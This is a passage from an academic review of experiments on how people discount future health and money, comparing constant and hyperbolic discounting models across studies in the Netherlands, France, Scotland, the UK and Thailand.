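Attema and Lipman avoided both problems by fixing the duration, as Bleichrodt, Gao and Rohde had done. Both of their treatments relieve back pain for exactly one week, so the value of the relief cancels out. The researchers also expected participants to concentrate more on the date if the duration never changed. However, a treatment that relieves chronic pain for exactly a week is not very realistic.

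The students had to assume they had moderate pain and moderate problems with walking and their usual activities. Attema and Lipman treated this health state as the neutral starting point, but to a healthy student it may feel like a loss. They cite evidence that healthy people usually adopt a worse starting point when told to, but they did not check whether their students did.

### Tests of constant discounting

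The health economists John Cairns and Marjon van der Pol first studied choices about saving lives. They asked members of the public how many lives saved later would be as good as a given number saved sooner. *Saving future lives* (1997) compared three models on the answers and found more support for proportional discounting, and to a lesser extent for hyperbolic discounting, than for a constant rate. Cairns and van der Pol compared the same models in *Constant and decreasing timing aversion for saving lives* and also found substantial evidence against a constant rate.

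Cairns and van der Pol then turned to non-fatal illnesses. For *The estimation of marginal time preference in a UK-wide sample (TEMPUS) project* (2000), they sent questionnaires to 5,120 adults in England, Scotland and Wales. In one version, respondents imagined that they would fall ill in two years, with moderate pain and some problems with their usual activities. A minor treatment could postpone the illness, and respondents stated the maximum number of days they could be ill later for the treatment to still be worthwhile. Someone who would accept at most 26 days of illness in year 7 instead of 20 days in year 2 has an implied annual discount rate of (26/20)^(1/5) − 1, or 5.4%.

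Each respondent answered six questions, three about an illness due in two years and three about one due in three years. Treatment postponed the illness by 2 to 13 years. The median implied discount rate was 6.1%, far below the medians of 16% to 41% in the same researchers' survey of 473 people about saving lives.

The discount rate for a person's own health fell by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional year of postponement. This calculation assumes that every day of illness is equally bad, but the fall is much larger than the spurious one in the example above. The rate was also 3.8 points lower when the illness was originally due in three years instead of two. This second effect is better evidence because, for an original spell of a given length, someone with a constant discount rate would name the same number of days whenever the postponement began, however bad each extra day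 felt.

Cairns and van der Pol also fitted four discount functions to the answers of the roughly 100 people in each group who had positive discount rates. The table shows the adjusted R², which measures how well each function fitted.

| Discount function | Own health | Other people's health |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Proportional (Mazur) | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Power (Harvey) | 0.22 | 0.37 |
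| Generalized hyperbolic | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The exponential function fitted worst in both groups. However, six answers per person were too few to fit a function to each individual, so the researchers pooled everyone's answers. Pooling can make discounting look hyperbolic. If one person discounts at a constant 2% per year and another at a constant 15%, the average of their discount weights implies an annual rate of 8.1% over one year but 5.7% over fifteen. This problem largely does not apply to the effects of delay and starting date, because every respondent faced short and long delays and both starting dates.

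Only about one in six people returned these questionnaires, even though the researchers had chosen areas where many people owned their homes in order to raise the response rate. University graduates were overrepresented. The sample is still more varied than the student samples in most other experiments on health.

In *A comparison of the discounted utility model and hyperbolic discounting models* (2002), van der Pol and Cairns again report that choices violated stationarity and that three hyperbolic functions fitted better than a constant rate. The design is so similar that the paper probably uses the same data, so it should not count as a separate confirmation.

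In a later experiment with 203 university students, *Descriptive validity of alternative intertemporal models for health outcomes* (van der Pol and Cairns, 2011) tested more directly which kind of hyperbolic model describes health choices. It again found violations of stationarity, and the students discounted both the initial delay and further delays at a decreasing rate. This favors generalized hyperbolic discounting, because quasi-hyperbolic discounting allows the rate to drop only once.

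### Severe pain for less time

Bleichrodt and Johannesson found another way to avoid assumptions about the utility of duration. They asked 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam to choose between two descriptions of the next 20 years, one with four years of mild back pain and the other with one to three years of severe back pain. The pain started at the same time in both, and the students would be in full health for the rest of the 20 years.

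Let m be the number of years of severe pain that makes a person indifferent. During those m years, choosing severe pain makes her worse off. From then until the end of the fourth year, she is better off, because she is healthy instead of in mild pain. She is indifferent when

(weight of years m to 4) / (weight of years 0 to m) = [u(mild) − u(severe)] / [u(healthy) − u(mild)]

If the pain starts later, the right-hand side stays the same. Under exponential discounting, both weights on the left shrink by the same factor, so m does not change. If the discount rate falls with delay, the later years lose less weight than the earlier ones. The person then becomes more willing to suffer first and benefit afterwards, so m must rise to keep her indifferent.

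Each student made three choices, one about pain starting immediately, one about pain starting in a year and one about pain starting in three years. The researchers randomly varied the length of severe pain and estimated the length at which the group would be indifferent. The mean was 1.6 years when the pain started immediately, 1.9 years when it started in a year and 2.1 years when it started in three years, as decreasing impatience predicts.

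It is less clear whether the change came only from the loss of immediacy. The increase was significant over the first year of delay, but not over the next two years. However, a second estimation method, which did not assume normally distributed errors, gave medians of 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1 years, with no sudden jump at the start.

The experiment also has two limits that single dated outcomes avoid. It requires separability, because each option describes a whole sequence of health states. And because each student made only one choice per delay, the results describe the group and don't show how many individuals had decreasing or increasing impatience.

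### Doctors choosing for themselves and their patients

General practitioners (GPs) regularly help people choose between faster- and slower-acting treatments. *A Comparison of Professional and Private Time Preferences of General Practitioners* therefore asked GPs in Scotland to choose between 14 days free of mild chronic pain and a longer period of full health two or four weeks later. The earlier relief began either immediately or in two weeks. Of the 296 GPs who gave usable answers, 159 chose for themselves and 137 for a patient.

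A GP with decreasing impatience needs fewer extra days of health to accept the same wait when both treatments start later. Comparing answers to the same list of choices at two dates tests for this pattern without assuming anything about the utility of a healthy day. Impatience decreased in 18% of the comparisons, was constant in 34% and increased in 48%.

Some of these changes were small enough to be errors. When the researchers ignored changes of a single row in the list, 56% of comparisons showed constant impatience, 32% showed increasing impatience and 12% showed decreasing impatience. Random errors alone are unlikely to explain why increasing impatience was still more common than decreasing impatience.

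Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to all the answers gave a β of 1.037 and a discount rate of 1.7% per week, assuming that utility is linear in healthy days. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the average GP would find 14 days of health in two weeks about as good as 14 days now. That is hard to believe of people who otherwise discount heavily, so the model may be too restrictive to describe their choices.

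The researchers suggest that doctors may be willing to wait only a limited time. A patient suffers until treatment begins, so a doctor may insist on ending the pain by a certain date. If both treatments start later, the slower one may miss that date. If so, increasing impatience would be a reaction to prolonged suffering and would not necessarily appear in choices between sums of money.

### A week of relief from back pain

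Attema and Lipman were the first to use Rohde's DI-index for health. They offered students a less effective treatment immediately, in two months or in four months, and asked how long they would wait for a more effective one. After exclusions, 75 students remained in the task about their own health, and each provided two index values. Of these 150 values, 56% showed decreasing impatience, 27% constant impatience and 17% increasing impatience.

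The mean index was 0.24 per month when the less effective treatment moved from now to month 2, and 0.08 when it moved from month 2 to month 4. A few very high values raised the means, but the medians also fell, from 0.09 to 0.05. Attema and Lipman see this as evidence of quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

The fall is steeper than generalized hyperbolic discounting predicts. Under that model, a person whose index is 0.24 at the start should still have an index of 0.16 at month 2. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts an index of zero once both treatments are in the future, but 42 of the 75 students had decreasing impatience over the second interval, the same number as over the first. Neither model fits the whole pattern, although the averages combine people who may discount in different ways.

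### Preferring bad outcomes sooner

The choice lists in this experiment did not allow for negative discounting. Some people want to get something unpleasant over with or save a pleasant experience for later, which in the discounted utility model means that the weight on an outcome grows with delay.

In the TEMPUS survey, 10 of the 150 people who answered about their own health had mostly negative discount rates, and another 19 had mostly zero rates. Respondents who considered the illness severe were about ten percentage points more likely to have negative rates. Cairns and van der Pol attribute this to dread, since postponing a serious illness means worrying about it for longer.

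The apparent prevalence of negative discounting depends on the type of question. Among respondents who stated a number of days, 9% had an average discount rate below −3%, compared with 24% in a separate group who chose between pairs of illnesses that differed in date and length. The researchers suspect that some people in the second group found the choices too complex and used a rule of thumb.

In *Good things come to those who wait* (2020), Lipman and Attema allowed for negative discounting. They gave 98 students choices involving gains and losses in health, each lasting one month. The gains were temporary relief from chronic back pain. For the losses, the students imagined catching a disease while in good health that was fatal without treatment, and chose between treatments whose side effects would make them worse off.

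Before the lists, the students said whether they would rather have a gain or loss sooner or later than in eight months. For their own health, 85% wanted gains sooner, but 79% also wanted losses sooner. The 79% may overstate how many people want to get bad outcomes over with, because the side effects began as soon as the treatment did. Students who wanted the side effects sooner may have wanted an earlier cure for a fatal disease. In the TEMPUS survey, where postponing the illness had no such disadvantage, few people wanted it sooner.

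The DI-index needs a small change to work for negative discounters, who would never choose a small gain sooner over a large one later. Lipman and Attema therefore reversed the dates for them, offering a choice between the large gain sooner and the small one later.

The same reversal works for losses. Suppose a student wants to get losses over with, and finds severe side effects now as bad as mild ones in month 10. If the severe side effects come in month 4 instead, she finds them as bad as mild ones in month 12. The severe side effects have been delayed by four months and the mild ones by two, so Rohde's index is (2 − 4)/(4 × 10), or −0.05 per month. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from ten months to eight, so a given difference in time matters more to her when it is further away.

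Lipman and Attema call this decreasing patience. If the gap grows instead, the index is positive and a negative discounter has increasing patience. For positive discounters, the index keeps its usual meaning.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The gap between the dates shrank more often than it grew, although the paper's title refers to decreasing impatience. The table gives counts of index values for the more common kind of discounting in each task, which was positive for gains and negative for losses.

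| Task | Gap grows | Gap stays the same | Gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own health, gains | 51 | 18 | 76 |
| Other people's health, gains | 67 | 7 | 74 |
| Own health, losses | 46 | 13 | 75 |
| Other people's health, losses | 38 | 21 | 58 |

For gains in their own health, students showed increasing impatience in 52% of cases, compared with 17% in the earlier experiment. The median index did not differ significantly from zero in any task, and the index was not significantly higher when one of the treatments was available immediately.

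Many of the answers were contradictory. For example, a student might find the weaker treatment now as good as the stronger one in month 7, but the weaker treatment in month 4 as good as the stronger one in month 6. Since she wants relief sooner, she also prefers the weaker treatment now to the weaker one in month 4, and the stronger treatment in month 6 to the stronger one in month 7, so her preferences are circular.

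Such answers always count as increasing impatience, because the date of the stronger treatment moves forward when it should move back. They made up 10% to 49% of answers, depending on the task and interval. Only eight students gave answers that allowed all eight of their index values to be calculated without a contradiction. Lipman and Attema still reached similar conclusions when they left out the contradictory answers, and only 10% of answers were contradictory in the first interval for gains in own health. The contradictions are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

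The way the researchers asked the questions may also have mattered. In the 2018 experiment, the date of the weaker treatment moved steadily from now to month 2 and month 4, which made it easy for students to adjust their answers. In 2020, the dates came in random order, and students first answered in years and then refined their answer in months. A student who thinks of "about two years" each time would name month 24 whether the weaker treatment started now, in month 4 or in month 8. Her wait would shrink from 24 months to 20 and then 16, and she would appear increasingly impatient, with index values of about −0.04 and −0.05. For gains in own health, half of the index values in the first interval lay between −0.06 and 0.02, so this kind of inattention could produce typical results.

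The two experiments also excluded different people. The 2018 experiment used lists with a shorter range of delays and lost many of the most patient students, while the 2020 lists extended to 40 years. Even with the longer lists, the researchers could not calculate a fifth of the index values, nearly always because a student never switched. In 2018, Attema and Lipman also dropped nine students from the task about their own health because their answers implied that they did not want relief sooner. The 2020 experiment kept nearly everyone, including negative discounters.

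Lipman and Attema consider both noise and selection possible explanations. Their students filled out twelve similar lists for course credit, with no financial incentive. If the students' preferences were vague, the index may have measured the imprecision of their answers more than real differences between them. Alternatively, earlier experiments may have overestimated decreasing impatience by excluding inconsistent participants.

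Neither experiment establishes how common decreasing impatience is for health. The 2018 results are more orderly, but that may be partly because of the exclusions and the fixed order of the questions. The 2020 results are too noisy to establish that most people are increasingly impatient. Increasing impatience for health also appeared among Scottish GPs, so it is not limited to students or to measurements with the DI-index. The TEMPUS survey and Bleichrodt and Johannesson's experiment also provide evidence against a constant rate without relying on the index, but that evidence concerns groups and delays of years.

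### Own health and other people's health

Cairns and van der Pol found almost the same median discount rate for respondents' own health (6.1%) as for the health of a group of middle-aged patients (6.2%). They gave separate questionnaires to different respondents because people in a pilot study had found it hard to tell the two kinds of question apart.

When respondents chose between pairs of illnesses instead, the median rates for delays of 5, 8 and 13 years were 5.0%, 4.6% and 3.8% for their own health and 6.4%, 5.7% and 3.8% for other people's health. The medians varied more in *Estimating time preferences for health using discrete choice experiments*, from 5.5% to 9.1% for own health and from 7.8% to 14.7% for others' health.

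The GPs' discount rates did not differ significantly between choices for themselves and choices for a patient, and neither did the shares of GPs with decreasing and increasing impatience. But on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the same description of mild pain at 65 on average when they imagined having it themselves and 58 when they imagined a patient having it. Participants who read the same description may therefore imagine different states of health.

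Two studies suggest that people treat the near future differently mainly when their own health is involved. In the TEMPUS survey, moving the original illness from year 2 to year 3 lowered the discount rate by 3.8 percentage points for respondents' own health but only about 1.8 points for others' health. Cairns and van der Pol suggest that people have some idea of what they will be doing in the near future and do not want an illness to interfere with it.

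In Attema and Lipman's task about treating other patients, the mean DI-index was 0.08 in the first interval and 0.07 in the second, with no sign of the early drop the students had shown for their own health. The proportions with decreasing, constant and increasing impatience were similar in the two tasks. However, every student answered the questions about their own health first, and only 57 remained in the analysis of the second task. When Lipman and Attema randomized the order in 2020, they found no significant difference between own health and the health of others.

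## Health and money compared in the same people

Most of the experiments described so far measured preferences for either health or money. Comparing their results is risky because their participants, delays and methods also differed. Some researchers have therefore asked the same people about both.

### Different rates for health and money

Chapman and Elstein (1995), in *Valuing the Future*, reported two experiments in which people used different discount rates for health and money. In both domains, the rates were lower for longer delays and larger outcomes. In three more experiments, reported in *Temporal discounting and utility for health and money* (1996), Chapman found that a person's rates were fairly consistent within each domain, but that her rate for health poorly predicted her rate for money. Different utility functions for health and money did not explain this.

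Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, asked 118 Americans about health and money in an online study. On average, participants considered winning 250 dollars now as good as winning 395 dollars in a year, and 12 weeks of better health now as good as 21.2 weeks starting in a year, so they discounted health gains more than money gains. For losses, they discounted health less than money. Losing 250 dollars now was as bad as losing 267.50 dollars in a year, but 12 weeks of illness now was about as bad as 11.9 weeks a year later, so on average they hardly discounted illness.

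The health gain was also worth more to them, since 88% preferred the 12 weeks of better health to 250 dollars. People usually discount more valuable outcomes less, so this cannot explain the higher rate for health. Utility curvature might explain it, because the comparison assumes that 21.2 healthy weeks are 1.77 times as good as 12. If utility were instead proportional to duration to the power 0.8, outcomes delayed by one year would have the same weight, 0.63, for health and for money. With square-root utility for duration, the weight for health would be 0.75, and money would have the higher discount rate.

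Even a reliable difference in discount rates would not show whether impatience decreases more for health or for money. Hardisty and Weber's study of health used only one delay. Any discount function that gives the observed weight for money after one year also gives about the observed weight for health when raised to the power 1.25, and Prelec's measure of decreasing impatience is the same for both functions at every delay. Studies with several delays have a similar problem if they compare how many percentage points the rate drops, because that also depends on how high the rate is.

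### Four sequences from the same students

In 2016, Bleichrodt and colleagues directly compared the shape of discounting for health and money, using time trade-off sequences so that utility would cancel. They paid 75 students in Rotterdam 12 euros each to take part. The money questions compared 500 euros with a later 550 euros. The health questions compared two treatments that each gave a week of relief from chronic back pain. The weaker treatment removed only the pain, while the stronger one also reduced problems with walking from moderate to slight and ended problems with usual activities.

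Each student completed two four-step sequences about health and two about money. In each pair, one sequence started immediately and the other in week 4. The table shows the mean waits, calculated from the mean dates.

| Sequence | First wait (weeks) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, from now | 16.7 | 19.2 | 24.8 | 28.8 |
| Health, from week 4 | 13.1 | 17.3 | 23.4 | 25.8 |
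| Money, from now | 23.4 | 23.9 | 26.3 | 28.7 |
| Money, from week 4 | 21.8 | 22.6 | 21.7 | 25.0 |

The waits increased significantly in all four sequences (trend test, p < 0.01), indicating decreasing rather than constant impatience. The results also contradict quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which predicts a longer wait only when the worse outcome stops being immediate. The waits increased even in the two sequences that started in week 4, and in the other two after the researchers excluded data involving the present. In the health sequence that started immediately, the first two waits did not differ significantly, although quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts that the second would be longer.

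The individual analysis covers 63 students, because 12 had missing answers. The researchers classified each student by the sign of the area index.

| Sequence | Decreasing impatience | Constant impatience | Increasing impatience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, from now | 36 | 11 | 16 |
| Health, from week 4 | 32 | 15 | 16 |
| Money, from now | 30 | 11 | 22 |
| Money, from week 4 | 33 | 13 | 17 |

Decreasing impatience was the most common pattern everywhere, but between 25% and 35% of students had increasing impatience.

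### Does health depart further from a constant rate?

Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that people depart further from constant discounting for health than for money. As part of their evidence, they fitted the function e^(−ct) to the time curves. Prelec's measure for this function equals c at every delay, and the estimates of c were significantly higher for health than for money (p < 0.01).

However, c depends on the length of the waits as well as on convexity, because a time curve ends at zero and e^(−ct) can only get close to zero by falling quickly. Someone with constant impatience has a straight time curve and should have a c of zero, but fitting the function by least squares gives her a c of about 0.044 per week if each of her four waits is 10 weeks, and 0.022 if each is 20 weeks. Unless the researchers first rescaled the dates, the shorter waits for health would have raised c even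 if impatience had been constant in both domains. The money sequences add to this doubt, because the estimate of c was significantly higher for the sequence that started in week 4, although its mean waits were shorter and grew less.

The area index avoids this problem by rescaling each person's dates. If a sequence starts at t₀ and has four steps, each date becomes

dᵢ = (tᵢ − t₀) / (t₄ − t₀)

and the index is

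(1/4 − d₁) + (2/4 − d₂) + (3/4 − d₃)

The last date always becomes 1, so it adds nothing. Under constant impatience, the other rescaled dates are 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, and the index is zero. If the waits grow, the early dates fall below these values and the index is positive. If straight lines join the points on a person's time curve, the index is four times the area between the curve and the straight line for constant impatience. The index can also be zero when impatience is not constant, because the curve can cross the line and leave equal areas on both sides. These areas were almost equal for one student, whose impatience first decreased and then increased.

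The answers of participant 56 to the money questions show how small errors can change the classification.

| | Sequence from now | Sequence from week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (weeks) | 4, 8, 12, 15 | 7, 10, 14, 17 |
| Waits (weeks) | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 3 |
| Rescaled dates | 0.27, 0.53, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.46, 0.77 |
| Area index | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Classification | Increasing impatience | Decreasing impatience |

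If the last wait in the first sequence had been 4 weeks and the third wait in the second had been 3 weeks, both indices would be zero. Bleichrodt and colleagues think this student probably had constant impatience and made two one-week errors. Such errors are plausible, since when students answered the same question again later, the median difference from their original answer was one week.

An error of one week changes the index less when waits are long. A student with three waits of 25 weeks and a last wait of 24 has an index of −0.015, but she would still count as increasingly impatient because the classification uses only the sign. This makes the numbers of increasingly and decreasingly impatient students less reliable than they look. Of the 63 students, 9 switched between decreasing and increasing impatience in the health sequences, and 16 did in the money sequences.

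The comparison between health and money depends on which money sequence is used. The table shows the p-values for differences in the area index.

| | Money, from now | Money, from week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Health, from now | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Health, from week 4 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The index was significantly higher for health than for money only when the money sequence started immediately. The two significant results rely on the same money data, so they are not independent.

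The researchers calculated another index that adds up the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs. It was higher for health in all four comparisons, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.06. But this index also counts increasing impatience and random errors as departures. The waits for health were shorter on average, so an error of a week would have increased the index more for health than for money.

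The mean waits grow much more for health, but people with long waits influence these means the most. The experiment therefore gives only some support to the idea that impatience decreases more for health. In a master's thesis at the same university, *A Measurement of Decreasing Impatience by DI-index in Money and Health Domain*, Li (2015) used Rohde's index in both domains and found no departure from constant discounting for the group as a whole.

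### Which hyperbolic model fits the sequences

Bleichrodt and colleagues also calculated six hyperbolic factors from each sequence, one for each pair of steps. Generalized hyperbolic discounting requires all six to be equal and positive. The factors within a sequence did not differ significantly (p > 0.09), and the researchers conclude that generalized hyperbolic and proportional discounting describe the data best.

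This is weak support, because constant discounting also predicts equal factors, all of them zero, and most of the median factors were zero. The researchers still reject constant discounting because every sequence had at least one factor that differed significantly from zero. The factors were also noisy, so they may differ even where the researchers found no significant difference. When the researchers left out the six most impatient students, they could reject equal factors in the health sequence that started in week 4. Neither hyperbolic model can describe the students whose impatience increased.

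The researchers rejected Harvey's power function, (1 + t)^(−β), because it requires every factor to be 1. That requirement depends on the unit of time, which they measured in weeks. In the health sequence that started immediately, the mean first date was week 16.7. With t in weeks, the function then predicts a second date in week 312. With t in years, the required factor is 1 per year, or about 0.019 per week, and the function predicts week 39. The actual mean second date was week 36. The test therefore rejects the power function for time in weeks but does not settle whether it would fit with time in years.

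### Twenty years of health and purchasing power

A larger study by Attema and colleagues, published in 2018, favored constant discounting. To help evaluate prevention programs, two French public institutes wanted to know whether people discount health and money the same way over long periods. Professional interviewers visited 505 people aged 30 to 50, a representative sample for the Paris region.

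The study used the direct method over a period of 20 years. The health benefit was relief from mild but continuous back pain. For money, respondents imagined a 20% increase in their purchasing power. This meant they did not have to predict inflation, and it made money a continuous benefit, like health.

| Share of total weight before the date | Health (median year) | Money (median year) | No discounting |
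|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| One quarter | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| One half | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Three quarters | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| Seven eighths | 16.5 | 15.5 | 17.5 |

When Attema and colleagues estimated a constant discount rate for each person, the median was 6.5% per year for money and 2.2% for health. The gap is smaller when the rates are calculated from the median dates in people's answers, which give 4.4% for money and 2.7% for health. Rates varied greatly between people, and about 44% had a negative rate for health and about 30% had one for money.

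The researchers then fitted five discount functions to each person's answers. Three were constant, proportional and power discounting. The other two, dual exponential and periodic discounting, are flexible functions that also allow increasing impatience. The table shows the percentage of people whose answers each function fitted best.

| Discount function | Health | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 49.7% | 49.4% |
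| Proportional | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Power | 17.4% | 14.6% |
| Dual exponential | 18.6% | 6.0% |
| Periodic | 10.0% | 24.0% |

Constant discounting clearly did best, and it was the best model for both health and money for 27.9% of people. All five functions compared have only one parameter, because functions with two often could not be estimated from five dates. The comparison therefore left out quasi-hyperbolic and generalized hyperbolic discounting, so it does not show that half of the respondents had constant impatience.

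The estimates for proportional discounting are also implausible. For health, its median parameter was about 2,850 per year. A person with this value would give the first month as much weight as the rest of the 20 years, whereas the median respondent put the midpoint at year 9. The fitting procedure seems to have failed for many people, so the low share for proportional discounting is weak evidence against the model.

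Many answers also contain little information about how discount rates change with delay. About 40% of respondents gave extreme answers for health and 31% for money. For example, if someone always chose to have the benefit first, the researchers set her first three dates to zero. Her choices show that her discount rate was above 69%, but not how it changed. Excluding people with extreme answers did not change the researchers' conclusions about which function fitted best.

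Yadee, Permsuwan and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting money and health effects from communicable and noncommunicable diseases in Thailand*, repeated the study with 1,202 people aged 25 to 50 in Chiang Mai province. Their results were similar, with median discount rates of 6.2% for money and 1.3% for health. Constant discounting fitted 60% of people best when the choices were about money and 46% when they were about health. The estimates for proportional discounting were plausible, so a failed fitting procedure probably does not explain why constant discounting did well in both countries.

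The discount rate for health was 2.4% among people who answered about COVID-19 and 0.7% among those who answered about air pollution, so the rate for health may depend on the illness researchers choose. Extreme answers were even more common than in France, at 62% for health and 48% for money. The researchers excluded these answers from the estimates, so the median rate for health is based on only 451 of the 1,202 participants.

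In both countries, people discounted money more than health, unlike in Hardisty and Weber's results for gains. Yadee and colleagues also cite Amy Odum and colleagues' 2020 review of 53 articles, which found that people generally discount other outcomes more steeply than money. Attema and colleagues suggest that their rates were low partly because they did not assume linear utility. They also argue that the usual questions make low rates hard to express. A person with a discount rate of 5% per year would accept $262.50 in a year instead of $250 now, but the extra $12.50 may seem negligible next to a year's wait.

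### Why the two studies disagree about the shape

The 2016 and 2018 studies both avoid assumptions about utility, and they share an author, Han Bleichrodt. They differ in almost everything else.

| | Bleichrodt and colleagues | Attema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 75 students in Rotterdam | 505 people aged 30 to 50 in the Paris region |
| Health benefit | One week of relief from back pain | Years of relief from back pain |
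| Money benefit | A single payment | Years of higher purchasing power |
| Period covered | About two years on average | 20 years |
| Unit of time | Weeks | Whole years |
| Method | Time trade-off sequences | Direct method |
| Assumes separability | No | Yes |
| Allows negative discounting | No | Yes |

Much of the conflict could be explained by the use of whole-year answers, which can hide a falling discount rate, as the earlier example of a proportional discounter showed. Generalized hyperbolic discounting with an α of 0.012 per week, or about 0.6 per year, closely matches the mean health sequence that started immediately. Given a first date of week 16.7, it predicts that the next three dates will be weeks 36.7, 60.8 and 89.7. The actual means were 35.9, 60.7 and 89.5.

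Suppose a participant in the Paris study had an α of 0.6 per year and the same midpoint as the median respondent, year 9. Her discount rate would fall from about 11% per year at the start to less than 1% after 20 years. The table compares her dates with those of a constant discounter with the same midpoint and a rate of 2%.

| Share of total weight before the date | Constant | Generalized hyperbolic |
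|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 2.10 years | 1.96 years |
| One quarter | 4.30 years | 4.15 years |
| One half | 9.00 years | 9.00 years |
| Three quarters | 14.20 years | 14.32 years |
| Seven eighths | 17.01 years | 17.12 years |

The dates in the Paris study never differ by more than two months, so its results are compatible with the average decreasing impatience that the Rotterdam students showed for health. The students' waits grew less for money, so the difference would be even harder to detect there.

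Measuring in whole years is especially imprecise for the near future. If a person's quarter point is year 4, the next question divides those four years. Without discounting, she would be indifferent at year 2, but the procedure can only record a value halfway between two years, such as 1.5 or 2.5. Over this interval, 1.5 implies a discount rate of about 26% per year and 2.5 implies about −26%. The median answer of 1.5 could therefore come from people who discount the first years heavily or from people who hardly discount them.

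The unit of time is probably not the whole explanation, however. Attema and colleagues had earlier used the direct method with weekly payments, and constant discounting fitted better than generalized hyperbolic discounting there too. They thought this might be because all the payments were in the future, since many violations of constant discounting involve the present. But the Paris study included the present, and constant discounting still fitted best.

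The method may also affect how people think about time. Someone choosing between two periods of good health may want her life to improve over time, a consideration that doesn't arise when she is waiting for a single treatment. The Paris study also described dates by the respondent's age. Attema and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had much lower discount rates when times were described in this way than when they were described as delays. In another, hyperbolic discounting fitted better than exponential discounting when people saw delays but not when they saw calendar dates. A later study with a wider range of delays found that hyperbolic discounting fitted better with calendar dates too, so this explanation is uncertain.

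The effect of the sample is harder to judge. Students differ from people aged 30 to 50 in income and experience, but personal characteristics explained little of the variation in Paris. The Thai results make it less likely that the findings are specific to France, but they come from the same method. Separating the effect of the sample from that of the method would require using both methods with the same people.

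### How closely preferences for health and money are related

People who discount money heavily also tend to discount health heavily, but the relationship is not strong. The table includes the range that Hardisty and Weber report from Chapman's work.

| Study | Measure | Correlation between health and money |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman's studies | Discount rates | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Hardisty and Weber | Discount rates for gains | 0.35 |
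| Hardisty and Weber | Discount rates for losses | 0.39 |
| Attema and colleagues | Degree of discounting | 0.22 (Kendall's tau) |
| Yadee and colleagues | Degree of discounting | 0.20 (Kendall's tau) |
| Bleichrodt and colleagues | Area index | 0.11 to 0.48 |

Kendall's tau is usually lower than an ordinary correlation for the same data. With normally distributed data, a tau of 0.22 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, so these results are closer than they look.

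Chapman found much higher correlations within a single domain, about 0.6 to 0.8. Hardisty and Weber found that whether an outcome was a gain or a loss mattered more than its domain. Discount rates for gains and losses correlated at only 0.05 for money and 0.09 for health, far below the correlations between health and money for gains alone or losses alone.

The area index measures the shape of discounting, and its results are less clearly specific to each domain. The correlation between the two health sequences was 0.62, but between the two money sequences it was only 0.25. The money sequence that started immediately correlated more strongly with the health sequences (0.46 and 0.48) than with the other money sequence.

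Random errors weaken correlations. If the correlations within each domain show how reliable the index is, the correlation between health and money would average only about √(0.62 × 0.25), or 0.39, even if the same trait determined how impatience decreases in both domains. The four observed correlations average 0.33. This is a rough calculation for 63 students, but it suggests that people whose impatience decreases more for health may also show a larger decrease for money.

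Researchers have proposed several reasons why people might discount health and money at different rates. Attema and colleagues argue that a lower rate for health can be rational if incomes grow faster than health improves, because people will then be willing to give up more consumption for the same health benefit in the future. Hardisty and Weber suggest that choices about health are more emotional than choices about money. Their participants answered three puzzles that tempt people to give a quick but wrong answer. Those who did better discounted money gains less, but scores did not predict how much participants discounted health gains.

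In the experiment, preferences were more stable for health than for money. This is evidence against two possible explanations for why people's discounting of money might be closer to constant. Bleichrodt and colleagues considered whether market interest rates have this effect, and students also have more experience with decisions about money than about treatments. Both explanations suggest that preferences for money should be the more stable ones.

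Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that the students may have expected their incomes to change. The students were told that their back pain would stay the same, but were told nothing about future income, and many could expect to graduate and find a job within the period covered. Suppose a student with linear utility and a constant discount rate would normally wait 20 weeks to get 550 euros instead of 500. If she expects a job in week 50 to make money worth a tenth less to her, and her sequence starts now, her waits will be 20, 20, 10 and 20 weeks. Her impatience will seem to increase and then decrease, although her discount rate stays constant.

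## Other explanations of the same choices

An expected change in income is only one reason people's choices may suggest a changing discount rate even when the rate is constant. Someone who becomes more willing to wait when both options are further in the future may expect her circumstances to change, misjudge long delays, make mistakes or distrust the promise of a later reward. Researchers separate these causes by varying a factor that affects only one of them.

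### Outcomes that change in value

In *Weighted Temporal Utility*, Gerber and Rohde (2013) include such expectations in the model. They add each outcome to the consumption bₜ that a person expects to have at date t anyway. An amount x then raises her utility by u(bₜ + x) − u(bₜ), and she discounts this gain instead of u(x).

Suppose a person with square-root utility does not discount the future at all. She has 100 euros to spend this month and expects to have 200 in every later month. An extra 100 euros adds √200 − √100, or 4.14, to her utility this month, but only √300 − √200, or 3.18, in a later one. The later gain is 77% of the immediate one, so she chooses as if she had a β of about 0.77. When both options are in later months, she waits any length of time for the larger amount.

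As Gerber and Rohde point out, this is not irrational if her expectations are correct. She also has no reason to change her plans, because the extra value is tied to this particular month rather than to the present. But changing incomes cannot easily explain why the Rotterdam students also accepted longer and longer waits for the better back-pain treatment.

People also usually discount large amounts at lower rates than small ones, which economists call the magnitude effect. If the person in Rohde's earlier example has linear utility and discounts 100 euros at 10% per month and 120 euros at 8%, delaying both amounts by ten months lengthens the wait she will accept for the larger one from 2.3 months to 4.8. Her DI-index is 2.5/(10 × 2.28), or 0.11 per month, even though she discounts each amount at a constant rate.

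For this pair of amounts, she answers exactly as a generalized hyperbolic discounter with an α of 0.11 would. Every further ten months adds another 2.5 months to her wait, and her hyperbolic factor is always 0.11. A longer time trade-off sequence with the same two amounts would not distinguish her from such a discounter.

The direct method can distinguish a discount rate that falls with delay from one that depends only on the size of the benefit, because it compares equal benefits in different periods. If the rate depends only on size, it will be the same in every period. Constant discounting fit the data well in Attema and colleagues' two studies, which is consistent with this explanation, although in one of them the use of whole-year answers could have hidden a falling rate.

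### Long and short intervals

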